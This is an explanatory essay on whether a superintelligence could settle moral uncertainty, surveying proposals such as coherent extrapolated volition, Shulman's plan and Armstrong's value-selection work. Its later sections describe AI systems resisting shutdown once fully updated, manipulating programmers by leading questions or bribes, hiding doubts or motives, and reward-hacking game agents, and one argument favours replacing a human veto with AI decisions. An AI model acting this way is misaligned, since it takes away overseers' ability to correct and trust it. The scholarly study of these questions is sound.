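His main argument starts from things people know but can't check. We know that stars too far away for us ever to see again still exist, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. He thinks philosophers also know less obvious things, such as that average utilitarianism is false. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, not for true beliefs about any of this, and they gained a general ability to reason as a by-product. If that ability gave people philosophical knowledge, AIs whose designers deliberately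 aim at clear thinking should gain more.

Someone might object that people can easily know moral facts because those facts depend on human attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people also claim to know whether God exists, which doesn't depend on our attitudes. And if morality did depend on what we would want under ideal conditions, an AI would find it easier to investigate, because what people would want in other circumstances can at least partly be checked.

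Another worry is that a being that can't feel pain might not understand why pain is bad. He expects AIs to pick up many of our intuitions from human writing, and if consciousness turns out to be necessary for moral thinking, he would build conscious AIs to do it.

The argument from evolution is only as strong as the claim that people have the relevant knowledge. Everyone agrees about the age of the universe, but philosophers who disagree about hens or future generations also disagree about who has the relevant knowledge. If we know that average utilitarianism is false, however, we can solve Bostrom's puzzle without an exchange rate between total and average happiness, because only one of the two theories is left. A superintelligence that could eliminate theories this way would avoid many problems of comparing them.

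Bentham's Bulldog isn't sure that philosophical skill would come automatically with general intelligence. More reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more coherent while leaving it with the wrong starting points. At a minimum, he expects today's models to improve. He rates their current answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students. He thinks improved versions could outperform the best human philosophers without settling the questions on which philosophers disagree.

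### The escalating ladder

Recognising good philosophy is usually easier than producing it. Many philosophers can tell that Derek Parfit's work is excellent, but few could have written it. Bentham's Bulldog uses this difference as the basis for a training method he calls the escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AIs on their reasoning, and developers adjust the AIs until they reason somewhat better than the graders. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on, so that no grader has to judge work far above its own level.

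The graders assess how skilful the reasoning is and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusions, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion is evidence that the reasoning went wrong. Developers could also train several different graders, use each one to train an AI, and trust the answers on which those AIs agree.

He concedes that the ladder could fail in two ways. At some level, an AI's ability to recognise good philosophy may no longer exceed its ability to produce it. Or skill may not lead to truth, because the ideal Kantian may be exactly as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian. He replies that enough competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true, and enough competence in philosophy may likewise let a person see that a moral theory is true.

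Biologists, however, could test their competence against fossils and genes. Without such tests, errors could build up from one generation to the next. If each round had an independent 95% chance of rewarding real skill instead of persuasive writing, ten rounds would all go well only about 60% of the time. Convergence among the AIs offers some protection, but less if they all learned from the same human texts, because they could then share mistakes.

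### Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog sees more promise in a plan he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train many superintelligences, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. The rules might differ in whether they favour intuitions about particular cases or general principles, how they weigh simplicity against fit with the data, or how they extend lessons from science to other questions. Developers would test the superintelligences on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, then ask the best performers the questions whose answers can't be checked.

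This plan gives the AIs a track record, which moral philosophers lack. A method that has made thousands of accurate forecasts probably handles evidence well and avoids overconfidence, which should both help in ethics. The track record could also help with setting credences, since developers could check whether claims that an AI considers 48% likely turn out true about 48% of the time.

But the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about questions that can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two superintelligences could use the same methods but start from different intuitions, one that pain matters equally in any creature and the other that human pain matters more. They would do equally well in mathematics, physics and forecasting, so the donor couldn't use their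 records to decide which to trust about hens. He suggests that training for accuracy might also improve an AI's intuitions, and that developers could combine the views of several successful AIs. Neither suggestion shows which starting point is correct, though he could fairly reply that people face the same difficulty.

### Closer to the answer and right

A superintelligence could have more accurate moral beliefs than people and still make no better choices. If Theory 1 is true, a donor whose credence in it rises from 0.48 to 0.49 has more accurate beliefs but still gives the money to a health programme.

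Being nearly right about morality can also have very bad consequences. Bentham's Bulldog compares total utilitarianism with critical-level theories, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose some resources could support either a million lives at welfare 1 or a thousand lives at welfare 10, and the critical level is 5. The critical-level value of each population is the sum of its members' welfare after subtracting 5 from each.

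| | Total view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| A million lives at welfare 1 | 1,000,000 | −4,000,000 |
| A thousand lives at welfare 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The total view and the critical-level view are closely related, and both have serious defenders. But if the total view is true, an AI that follows the critical-level view achieves 1% of what was possible, and if the critical-level view is true, an AI that follows the total view makes the world much worse than if it had created nobody.

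Bentham's Bulldog argues from such cases that important decisions should be handed to AIs. He guesses that a world guided by a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of a world guided by the right values, and that a world with no moral guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise world. Even a 1% chance of the best world would then be worth more than a guaranteed unguided world, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the 60% estimate.

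However, this depends on what happens if the AI is wrong. In the table, if the critical-level view is true, an AI with a 99% chance of acting on it and a 1% chance of acting on the total view has an expected result of 0.99 × 5,000 − 0.01 × 4,000,000, or about −35,000. This is why it matters that he wants AIs that keep reflecting and don't fix their values too early. An AI that gave both views some credence could look for options that are good on both.

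### Coherent extrapolated volition

Older proposals were a response to the danger of giving a superintelligence a moral theory before anyone knows which is right. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce whatever theory we give it, exactly and for ever, throughout the universe. A genie told to minimise human suffering would painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

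Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) contrasts direct specification, in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, with what Bostrom calls indirect normativity. Under indirect normativity, designers describe a way of finding the right values and leave the superintelligence to carry it out.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) gives the best-known version of this argument. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him, since he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends the idea to everyone's moral views, proposing that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, to the extent that our wishes would then agree.

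Yudkowsky names three things that can weaken such a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to us now. He wants all three to count more heavily against bringing something about than against preventing something. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer.

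This approach allows for moral progress. An AI that permanently enforced the values of an earlier century might have preserved slavery, and Yudkowsky expects that some of our ordinary practices will horrify our descendants. It also allows for moral truth. He thinks it unlikely that there is one grand moral theory to discover, but if some argument would convince everyone with an open mind, extrapolated humanity would accept it. Extrapolated humanity might also wish to replace the procedure itself with a better one.

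The exchange-rate problem returns when people's wishes conflict. Yudkowsky suggests that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. If we multiply the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority wins when its members care more than six times as much. To know whether they do, the superintelligence would need a common scale for different people's preferences, and Fallenstein and Stiennon found that evidence about what people prefer doesn't supply one. Yudkowsky treated his rules for combining wishes as provisional. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the whole proposal only to designers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal.

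### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers a more direct instruction, which he calls moral rightness: the AI would work out what is objectively right and do it. This needs moral realism to be true, or a fallback in case it isn't. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that there is an objective morality and suggests telling the AI to shut down or do something harmless if it finds none. Bentham's Bulldog would have the AI act like a parliament of the theories people would hold after ideal reflection, with perhaps 50% of the seats for total utilitarians, 20% for critical-level theorists and 30% for people who think we have no moral reason to create extra happy lives.

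He quotes with approval a similar sequence in a document by the AI company Anthropic about its model Claude. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow a true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would develop towards. If there is no such consensus either, it should follow the document's own ideals, refined by reflection.

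Building a superintelligence to do what is morally right could be terrible for people even if it worked. Suppose the superintelligence finds that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. To maximise pleasure, it might convert everything within reach into machinery for producing pleasant experiences. Human brains are not the most efficient machinery for this, so we would probably all die.

Bostrom's other option, moral permissibility, is less demanding. The AI would pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as long as it did nothing morally impermissible. But on the version of utilitarianism he describes, an act is permissible only if no other would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If that theory is true, the two options lead to the same result.

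Bostrom says he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for people and animals and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. This would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure. Someone who measures the loss as a fraction, and who gives human survival even slightly more than a hundred-billionth of the weight they give to morality, should agree with him.

Haggstrom objects that the decision affects only our galaxy, so the others are irrelevant. Keeping the Milky Way for 10²⁴ thriving beings, he argues, might mean forgoing 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which would make it by far the most immoral act in history. He compares defending the choice because our galaxy is a small fraction of the total to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He nonetheless shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the galaxy.

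They disagree about whether to measure a loss against the whole range of possible outcomes or in absolute terms. The same disagreement can arise when normalising theories. In this case the superintelligence has already found the true moral theory, and people still have to decide how much weight to give morality against everything else they want.

In *Superintelligence 24*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2015) suggests that designers needn't choose between morality and human wishes in advance. If people care about objective morality, an AI that follows their extrapolated wishes will look for it and give it as much weight as they would on reflection.

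### Petersen's argument that a superintelligence would tend to be ethical

All these proposals require designers to give the AI a suitable aim. Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a superintelligence might become ethical even if its aim were to make as many paperclips as possible.

That aim leaves questions open, such as whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if nobody is left to use it. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard the AI used to correct its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is for the AI to look for the version of its goal that coheres best with everything else it believes and wants. He thinks coherence is too formal to count as a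 further goal.

An agent also has to be coherent over time. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. In a version by the philosopher Sharon Street, a woman named Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. To avoid working against itself, an agent has to take account of what its later selves will want.

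Software can copy and rewrite itself, so an AI has no sharp boundary between its later selves and its descendants. Petersen argues that it also has no sharp boundary between its earlier selves and its human designers. He concludes that the AI should try to make its goal cohere with its designers' goals and with everyone else's, because the designers' goals grew out of other people's. He suggests that finding a coherent policy among everyone's goals is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

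He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, since the argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. Six independent claims, each about 82% likely, would give that figure. He also admits an exception. If designers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the AI would have nothing to learn about its goal, and we "would still be in serious trouble".

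Coherence alone is not enough for ethics, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed with the example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. Petersen therefore relies on the AI's beliefs about how its goals are connected to those of its makers. This seems the weakest step in the argument, because a historian can understand why a king wanted a war without wanting it too. A paperclip maximiser could likewise study its designers' goals only to predict what they will do.

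### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Muehlhauser and Helm define an intelligent machine as one that is good at achieving its goals in many different environments. That definition does not imply that a moral argument would change those goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises this point, holding that almost any set of final goals is compatible with any level of intelligence. Haggstrom finds the thesis plausible but unproven. He allows that some unknown principle may ensure that any sufficiently intelligent being will discover morality and act on it, but guesses that there isn't one.

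Optimists can accept the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom said in a 2003 paper that a superintelligence's original motivations would be up to its designers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks designers could make AIs more compassionate and honest than evolution made people. He also stresses that people, too, can know what is right without acting on it. He expects that most people wouldn't care much if AIs reported that the suffering of wild animals matters enormously.

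He therefore doubts that keeping people in charge, with AIs as advisers, would be enough. A donor who always follows an adviser that is right 90% of the time scores 9 on average, but one who follows the advice only when it favours the health programmes will fund them every time and score 5.2, the same as with no advice. People are most likely to reject moral advice when it calls for a change they don't want. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule the world's best chess player.

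The comparison works only if the AI has the same goal as people. An AI that always knew which moral theory was true but wanted something else would do nothing for the hens, and without a veto nobody could correct it. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants strong evidence that AIs are not hiding other motives, and a period of testing on less important decisions, before people hand over the most important ones. If the handover comes early, he also wants a legal process for people to take back control.

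## The case that greater intelligence would not settle it

Bentham's Bulldog would let AIs make the most important decisions because he expects them to be right about morality more often than people are. That expectation is wrong if there are no moral truths, or if skill at everything else doesn't carry over to morality. An AI could also understand morality perfectly and not care about it, or try to learn people's values and end up with the wrong ones.

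### How much the facts could settle

Much moral disagreement may be about facts, which a superintelligence should be good at finding. Philosophical Multicore's blog post *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) predicts that facts will eventually resolve almost all of it. For example, some people think we should make existing people happier but have no reason to create new happy people. If no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, changing a person's life is much like creating a different person, and this view loses the distinction it depends on. The post also suggests that we could discover how to weigh one being's experiences against another's. A superintelligence might then tell the donor how much a caged hen suffers, which would remove some of the disagreement between Theory 1 and Theory 2.

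But the post also lists claims that no fact seems able to settle, such as the claim that an experience of a given intensity matters equally whoever has it. Someone could know exactly how much a hen suffers and still think this counts for less than the same suffering in a person. The author hopes Harsanyi's theorem will help, but it leads to a weighted sum of individual utilities and leaves the weights open. People do change their minds on such questions, and Peter Singer persuaded many, including the author, that equal interests deserve equal consideration. The author concedes, though, that we have no theory of what makes an argument for such a claim good. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether a superintelligence that persuaded everyone had also shown that they were right.

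### Six views of what there is to discover

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has long written about AI safety and philosophy. His *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes six possibilities about the nature of morality that he takes seriously. The table applies them to the donor.

| If this is true | A superintelligence could tell the donor |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share those values | How much hens matter, and it would probably care about them accordingly |
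| There are such facts, but they only partly control the beings who discover them | How much hens matter, though it might put other aims first |
| There are no such facts, but there is a correct way to turn emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences | What this donor should value, which may differ from what another donor should |
| There is no correct way, but each person's reflection would reach one stable result | What this donor would end up valuing |
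| A person's reflection could end in different places, depending on accidents such as the order of the arguments | Where each route leads, but not which one to take |
| There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational | Not even whether to maximise expected choiceworthiness |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* warns that philosophers disagree about what "realism" means, but the first two rows fit the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On that view, the donor's 0.48 is a credence in a claim that is either true or false. A superintelligence would need an exchange rate until it became certain of the answer, which might never happen. If every argument and intuition is as likely on Theory 1 as on Theory 2, the superintelligence is in the same position as Arbital's agent with the destroyed coin.

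On the views in the next two rows, morality depends on a person's attitudes after ideal reflection. Intelligence should help a great deal here, because what someone would want after reflection is largely a psychological question. Even the exchange rate could be a psychological question, if it depends on how strongly the donor would come to care about hens. But the answer would hold only for this donor, and serving several donors who reached different conclusions after reflection would raise again the scale problem that coherent extrapolated volition faces.

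Suppose instead that reflection has no single end point. A superintelligence simulates the donor's reflection 1,000 times, changing the order of the arguments, and the donor ends up accepting Theory 1 in 480 cases and Theory 2 in 520. These figures look like the original credences, but there is nothing left to learn. Learning which theory was true would have been worth up to 4.8 points to the donor, whereas knowing the result of every simulation is worth nothing because it doesn't favour either end point.

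If the order of the arguments affects the conclusion, whoever chooses the order can choose the result. Carlsmith describes a similar difficulty in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). If an AI can foresee that people's answer to a question will depend on how it words the question, it can't avoid influencing them by asking what they think.

Someone who denies moral truth may hold that all moral claims are false, or that they express attitudes and don't describe anything. Doubts of this kind have little effect on MEC. If the donor is 90% confident that nothing matters and divides the other 10% as before, the totals fall to 0.48 for the campaign and 0.52 for each health programme, and the ranking stays the same. But a superintelligence that was certain nothing mattered would score every option at zero, so it would have to rely on somebody's preferences to choose.

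If no fact makes one exchange rate correct, a superintelligence can keep the donor consistent by never changing the rate, but it can't discover which rate to use.

An optimist can reply that a superintelligence could at least help us find out which row of the table is true. It could run many reflections from different starting points and see whether they agree. Persistent disagreement would be evidence for the fifth row, but agreement would be harder to interpret, because it might reflect a moral fact or only something human minds have in common.

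### Whether philosophical skill comes with other skills

Even if there are moral truths, an AI could be superhuman at science and still be poor at finding them. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares an AI doing philosophy to an image generator drawing hands. Early image generators produced convincing landscapes but often drew hands with four or six fingers, partly because they had learned from few clear pictures of hands. Good philosophical writing is also scarce, and an AI would learn little from much of what people call philosophy.

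But developers had ways to fix the hands. Anyone can spot a sixth finger, the anatomy is well understood, and photographers can always take more pictures. It is much harder to tell whether an AI is getting better at philosophy, to say what principles good philosophy follows, or to produce more of it. Dai later noted that image generators had become much better at hands. This fits his explanation, since he had never expected hands to remain a hard problem.

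A commenter on the post asked why AIs couldn't learn philosophy from the existing literature, with people grading their work. The commenter also thought that we would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and would refuse to give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai answered that developers may optimise AIs for persuasion, and people may not know how to resist bad arguments that sound convincing. He added that we can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but perhaps not from a technology that lets people make their present values permanent, for instance to prove their loyalty to a religion. He is unsure whether any of this will happen, but says his uncertainty "leaves a lot of room for risk".

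Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is more optimistic about AIs' ability. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, and is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do it. One of his examples is whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this case, but we may still want an AI to extend them as we would. It would then have to learn ethics more like a culture than like mathematics. If he is right, a good record in mathematics and forecasting, which Shulman's plan relies on, would not show that an AI had learned ethics.

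Carlsmith also thinks that philosophical mistakes are often less serious than they sound. People make them all the time, usually without disaster. An AI that is unsure can often ask, and it doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. He does worry, however, about mistakes that become permanent, perhaps in early decisions about settling space or governing the world. By contrast, if an AI gives the donor bad advice, the donor can still send next year's gift somewhere else.

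### Philosophical doubt and obedience

In December 2025 Dai argued that philosophical competence may also conflict with alignment, in the sense of serving people's values or intentions. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent philosopher should be unsure what values are. An AI that shared this uncertainty would give some credence to moral realism, and an objective morality could require it to act against people's wishes. It would also give some credence to the view that its real values are the ones it would reach through its own reflection. It therefore couldn't be certain that it ought to serve people.

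Dai thinks that a competent person who is uncertain about morality should gather generally useful resources, avoid possible moral catastrophes and wait for moral philosophy to make progress. A competent AI would seem to have reason to do the same for itself. Training it to be reliably loyal could therefore make it worse at philosophy. It might deny that there are moral truths because that position is the easiest to combine with loyalty. Or it might accept that metaethics is uncertain but never apply this to its own values, or hide its doubts. Dai is still unsure how much weight to give this argument.

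One way to avoid the conflict would be to divide the work among AI systems. Some could study philosophy without acting on their conclusions, others could plan on behalf of people, and others could follow instructions. People would then have to decide which conclusions to accept, and they might reject the ones they disliked, as Bentham's Bulldog fears. An AI that doubts it ought to serve people might still find serving them the best policy for now, because a world in which people can correct mistakes keeps more options open.

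### Understanding morality without caring about it

Some philosophers think a superintelligence would probably act morally because it would reason well about morality. Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence, like people, could ask whether its goals make sense, and that it should see that making paperclips is not worth devoting itself to. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

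Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replies that the orthogonality thesis is about an agent's final goals, and that it allows a superintelligence to be the best moral philosopher there is. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it can see that this goal is morally bad and still have no reason to change it, because changing it would usually mean fewer paperclips. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares this to a footballer whose goal is for his team to win. If he came to want something else, he might join the opposing side, which would make his team less likely to win.

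People do revise their final goals, however. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be drives such as hunger and the need for oxygen, which we don't revise. This reply seems weak, because the goals we argue about in ethics are rarely such drives. He also replies that AIs may differ from people. Developers usually train an AI with reinforcement learning, in which it learns to maximise a reward that they specify. They can train a very capable system on almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of a superintelligence's skills from just any reward.

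Häggström's more ambitious argument combines moral realism with internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, it would seemingly have to be motivated to follow them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% internalism. If these answers were independent, about 27% would accept or lean towards both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

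Even so, Dung argues, internalism doesn't make a superintelligence safe. Internalists know that someone could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no motivation to be good, but they say this person isn't making genuine moral judgements. They would say the same about a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which "is not comforting". Bostrom makes a similar point in a passage that the forum post *the domain of orthogonality* quotes. Even if anyone who fully comprehends the moral facts must act on them, an agent could be flawless at planning and prediction without that comprehension.

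Dung's argument shows that more intelligence need not bring better goals, but it doesn't show how likely bad goals are.

### Principles that no utility function can satisfy

Designers who want to build morality into a utility function face a further difficulty, because some widely held moral principles contradict one another. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about how to rank populations. The simplest of them involves four principles:

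- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have lives barely worth living.
- Dominance Addition: making everyone better off and also adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality Aversion: if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, even at a level only a little above that of the worse-off group.
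- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Each principle sounds reasonable, but together they rank the outcomes in a circle. In the table, a billion people stands for whatever number is large enough for Inequality Aversion to apply.

| Population | Compared with the row above | Principle |
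|---|---|---|
| P: a million people at welfare 100 | | |
| Q: the same million at 101, and 999 million others at 1 | at least as good | Dominance Addition |
| R: a billion people at 2 | at least as good | Inequality Aversion |
| S: a billion people at 3 | better | Egalitarian Dominance |
| P again | at least as good | Quality |

Satisfying all the principles would require P to be better than itself. A utility function gives each population one number, so it must break at least one of the principles. The total view breaks Quality, because S contains 3 billion units of welfare and P only 100 million. The average view breaks Dominance Addition, because average welfare falls from 100 in P to 1.1 in Q.

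Eckersley thinks this already matters for systems that allocate doctors' time or laboratory tests, because they trade some people's length and quality of life against other people's. Learning a utility function from human judgements wouldn't help, since any function they learned would have the same problem. He argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective function in the strict sense and should leave some comparisons uncertain.

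His theorems show how much uncertainty this requires. The system can't leave only the comparison between P and S open, because the other three comparisons imply that S is better than P. At least two comparisons must therefore be uncertain. If the system instead has credences about which population is better, each possible ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one must be 25% or more. In general, for a circle with *m* steps, at least one must be 1/*m* or more.

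If a system divides its credence among rankings of populations and maximises expected choiceworthiness, it still gives each population a single number, the credence-weighted average of its scores, so its choices break at least one principle. Eckersley therefore suggests that the system could instead choose at random among the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, or ask for supervision when no action is clearly best. If it leaves some comparisons undecided, it gives up completeness, one of the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

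A defender of utility functions can reply that one of the four principles is false. Philosophical Multicore suggests that people find a huge population of slightly happy people unattractive only because we are bad at imagining large numbers. If a superintelligence could show this, we could reject Quality, and the circle would disappear. The theorem proves that no agent can satisfy all four principles, but an agent might discover which one is mistaken. Eckersley objects to building any such choice into AI systems while people remain so uncertain and divided.

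He also suspects that uncertainty would make powerful AIs safer. He conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

### Uncertainty that ends in the wrong place

Moral uncertainty might make an AI safer by giving it a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct, considers them equally likely and believes that people act on the correct one. It would score 10 by maximising the correct function and 0 by maximising either of the others, so its expected score from guessing is about 3.3. If it lets people shut it down and pursue their own aims less efficiently, they will score 6 on the correct function, so it should let them.

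But the AI could instead stay on, watch what people do until it knows which function is correct, and then maximise that function. If learning lowers its score by 1 point, it will score 9. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the AI has learned everything it can from people, it no longer has a reason to defer to them.

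This would do no harm if one of the three functions were the right one. People would get 9 instead of 6 by their own values, so switching the AI off would be a mistake. It is dangerous if the correct function is not among the three, because the AI then gives that function a probability of zero, which Bayes's rule can never raise. If people rush to switch the AI off, it may conclude that it was maximising the wrong one of the three functions, but it can't conclude that all three are wrong. It still expects to score 9, even if its plan would be worth nothing by people's real values.

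The trouble therefore comes from a bad prior, meaning the probabilities the AI started with. This is a good defence of moral uncertainty against the charge that it by itself makes AIs disobedient. But designers wanted a working off switch in case they got the prior wrong. The AI's uncertainty doesn't provide that safeguard if the AI resists the switch whenever its prior leads it to expect a better result from staying on.

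Even if designers gave some probability to every utility function that a computer program can express, they would still have to tell the AI how people's values show up in their behaviour. Suppose that donors who would favour hens on reflection give to health programmes 80% of the time out of habit, and donors who would favour health do so 90% of the time. The AI wrongly assumes that the donors who would favour hens give to health programmes only 10% of the time. If it sees someone give to health programmes ten times in a row, and treats the gifts as independent, it multiplies the odds that this person favours health by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The correct factor is (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2. Better arithmetic and more observations would only make the AI more certain of its answer.

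These problems may be less serious in practice. Current best guesses about human values might be good enough for a while, if research on how people think keeps pace with AI. An AI with any reasonable uncertainty about human values should also learn that people don't want to die, because this is so obvious. The answers to questions such as how much hens matter are less obvious, so an error in the prior about them is more likely to go unnoticed.

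### Agents that influence what they learn

An AI that is still learning its values already has some, and these may give it a reason to avoid learning certain things. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an example based on a comedy sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to make cakes or cause deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is right.

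Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which count cakes and deaths at half weight each. If it asks which values are right, it expects an equal chance of making one cake or causing three deaths, for an average score of 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. This error is easy to correct by having the agent judge each future action by the values it will then know to be right. Asking then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, more than the 1.5 for not asking.

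But a more intelligent agent may predict the answer. Suppose it works out that the programmer will say "cake", but its values stay evenly divided until it hears this. Asking then leads to one cake and a score of 1, while not asking still scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths. If cakes were the easier option, it would be eager to ask. Armstrong describes how an agent like this could get the answers it wanted by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, asking leading questions or offering bribes. Greater intelligence would make it better at all of these.

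His remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Nothing the agent does may change the average of the credences it expects to have later:

expected future C(Tᵢ), given action *a* = present C(Tᵢ)

An agent that already knows it will hear "cake" must therefore value only cake now, and gains nothing by staying silent. But suppose the agent will find out which option is easy before it acts, and it expects the programmer to say that the right option is the hard one. Hearing that would reduce its expected score from 1.5 to 1 but leave its average credences in cake and death unchanged, so the agent could meet the condition and still avoid the conversation. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He isn't sure how to build an agent that meets this stronger condition, or whether it is too strict to be useful.

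He also describes a simpler design. When the agent's utility function changes from u to v, it receives a correction that makes up for the difference:

new utility = v − E(v, if the change happens) + E(u, if it doesn't)

On average, the new utility equals what the agent would have expected if it had kept u, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. The correction works only if the agent's utility is bounded, or if the agent can produce only a bounded amount of it. Even then, before the change the agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for the slightest gain in what it values now. The agent is also equally willing to adopt good and bad values, so its designers still have to find a process that leads it to good ones.

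## What has been observed in people and in AI systems

Hopes and doubts about a morally wise superintelligence both depend on claims about how well people and machines reason about morality now, and researchers have tested some of these claims. Their experiments measure three easily confused things: whether a moral judgement impresses other people, whether it stays the same when nothing relevant changes, and whether it is correct. The donor needs a correct answer about hens, but correctness is by far the hardest of the three to measure.

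### Professional philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports that the order in which people read two cases affected philosophers' moral judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. If training in ethics made moral judgements more reliable, the effect should have been smaller in philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later tested whether expertise or careful thought would reduce such effects, in an experiment described in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*.

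The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was to flip a switch to divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it would kill one person. The other was either to push a hiker into its path or to drop someone into its path through a trapdoor.

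People who read the switch case first rated it 3.2 on average, slightly on the good side of neutral. People who had just read about pushing or dropping someone rated it 4.2. The order also affected whether people saw any moral difference between the two cases.

| | Same rating for both cases, switch first | Same rating for both cases, switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
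| Drop and switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The specialists in ethics changed the most, but there were only 99 of them, so their larger shift could be due to chance.

Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-quarter chance of saving everyone. In cases like this, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options were described by how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

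Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about other ways of describing each case. They took about twice as long as the other half, but the order and wording of the cases affected their answers no less.

In the philosophers' defence, "200 people will be saved" may mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because experts on framing effects would know the numbers are meant to be exact. A more serious limit is that all the cases were short puzzles about imaginary emergencies. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect the leading specialists on these puzzles would give the same answers in either order, though they have no data to confirm it.

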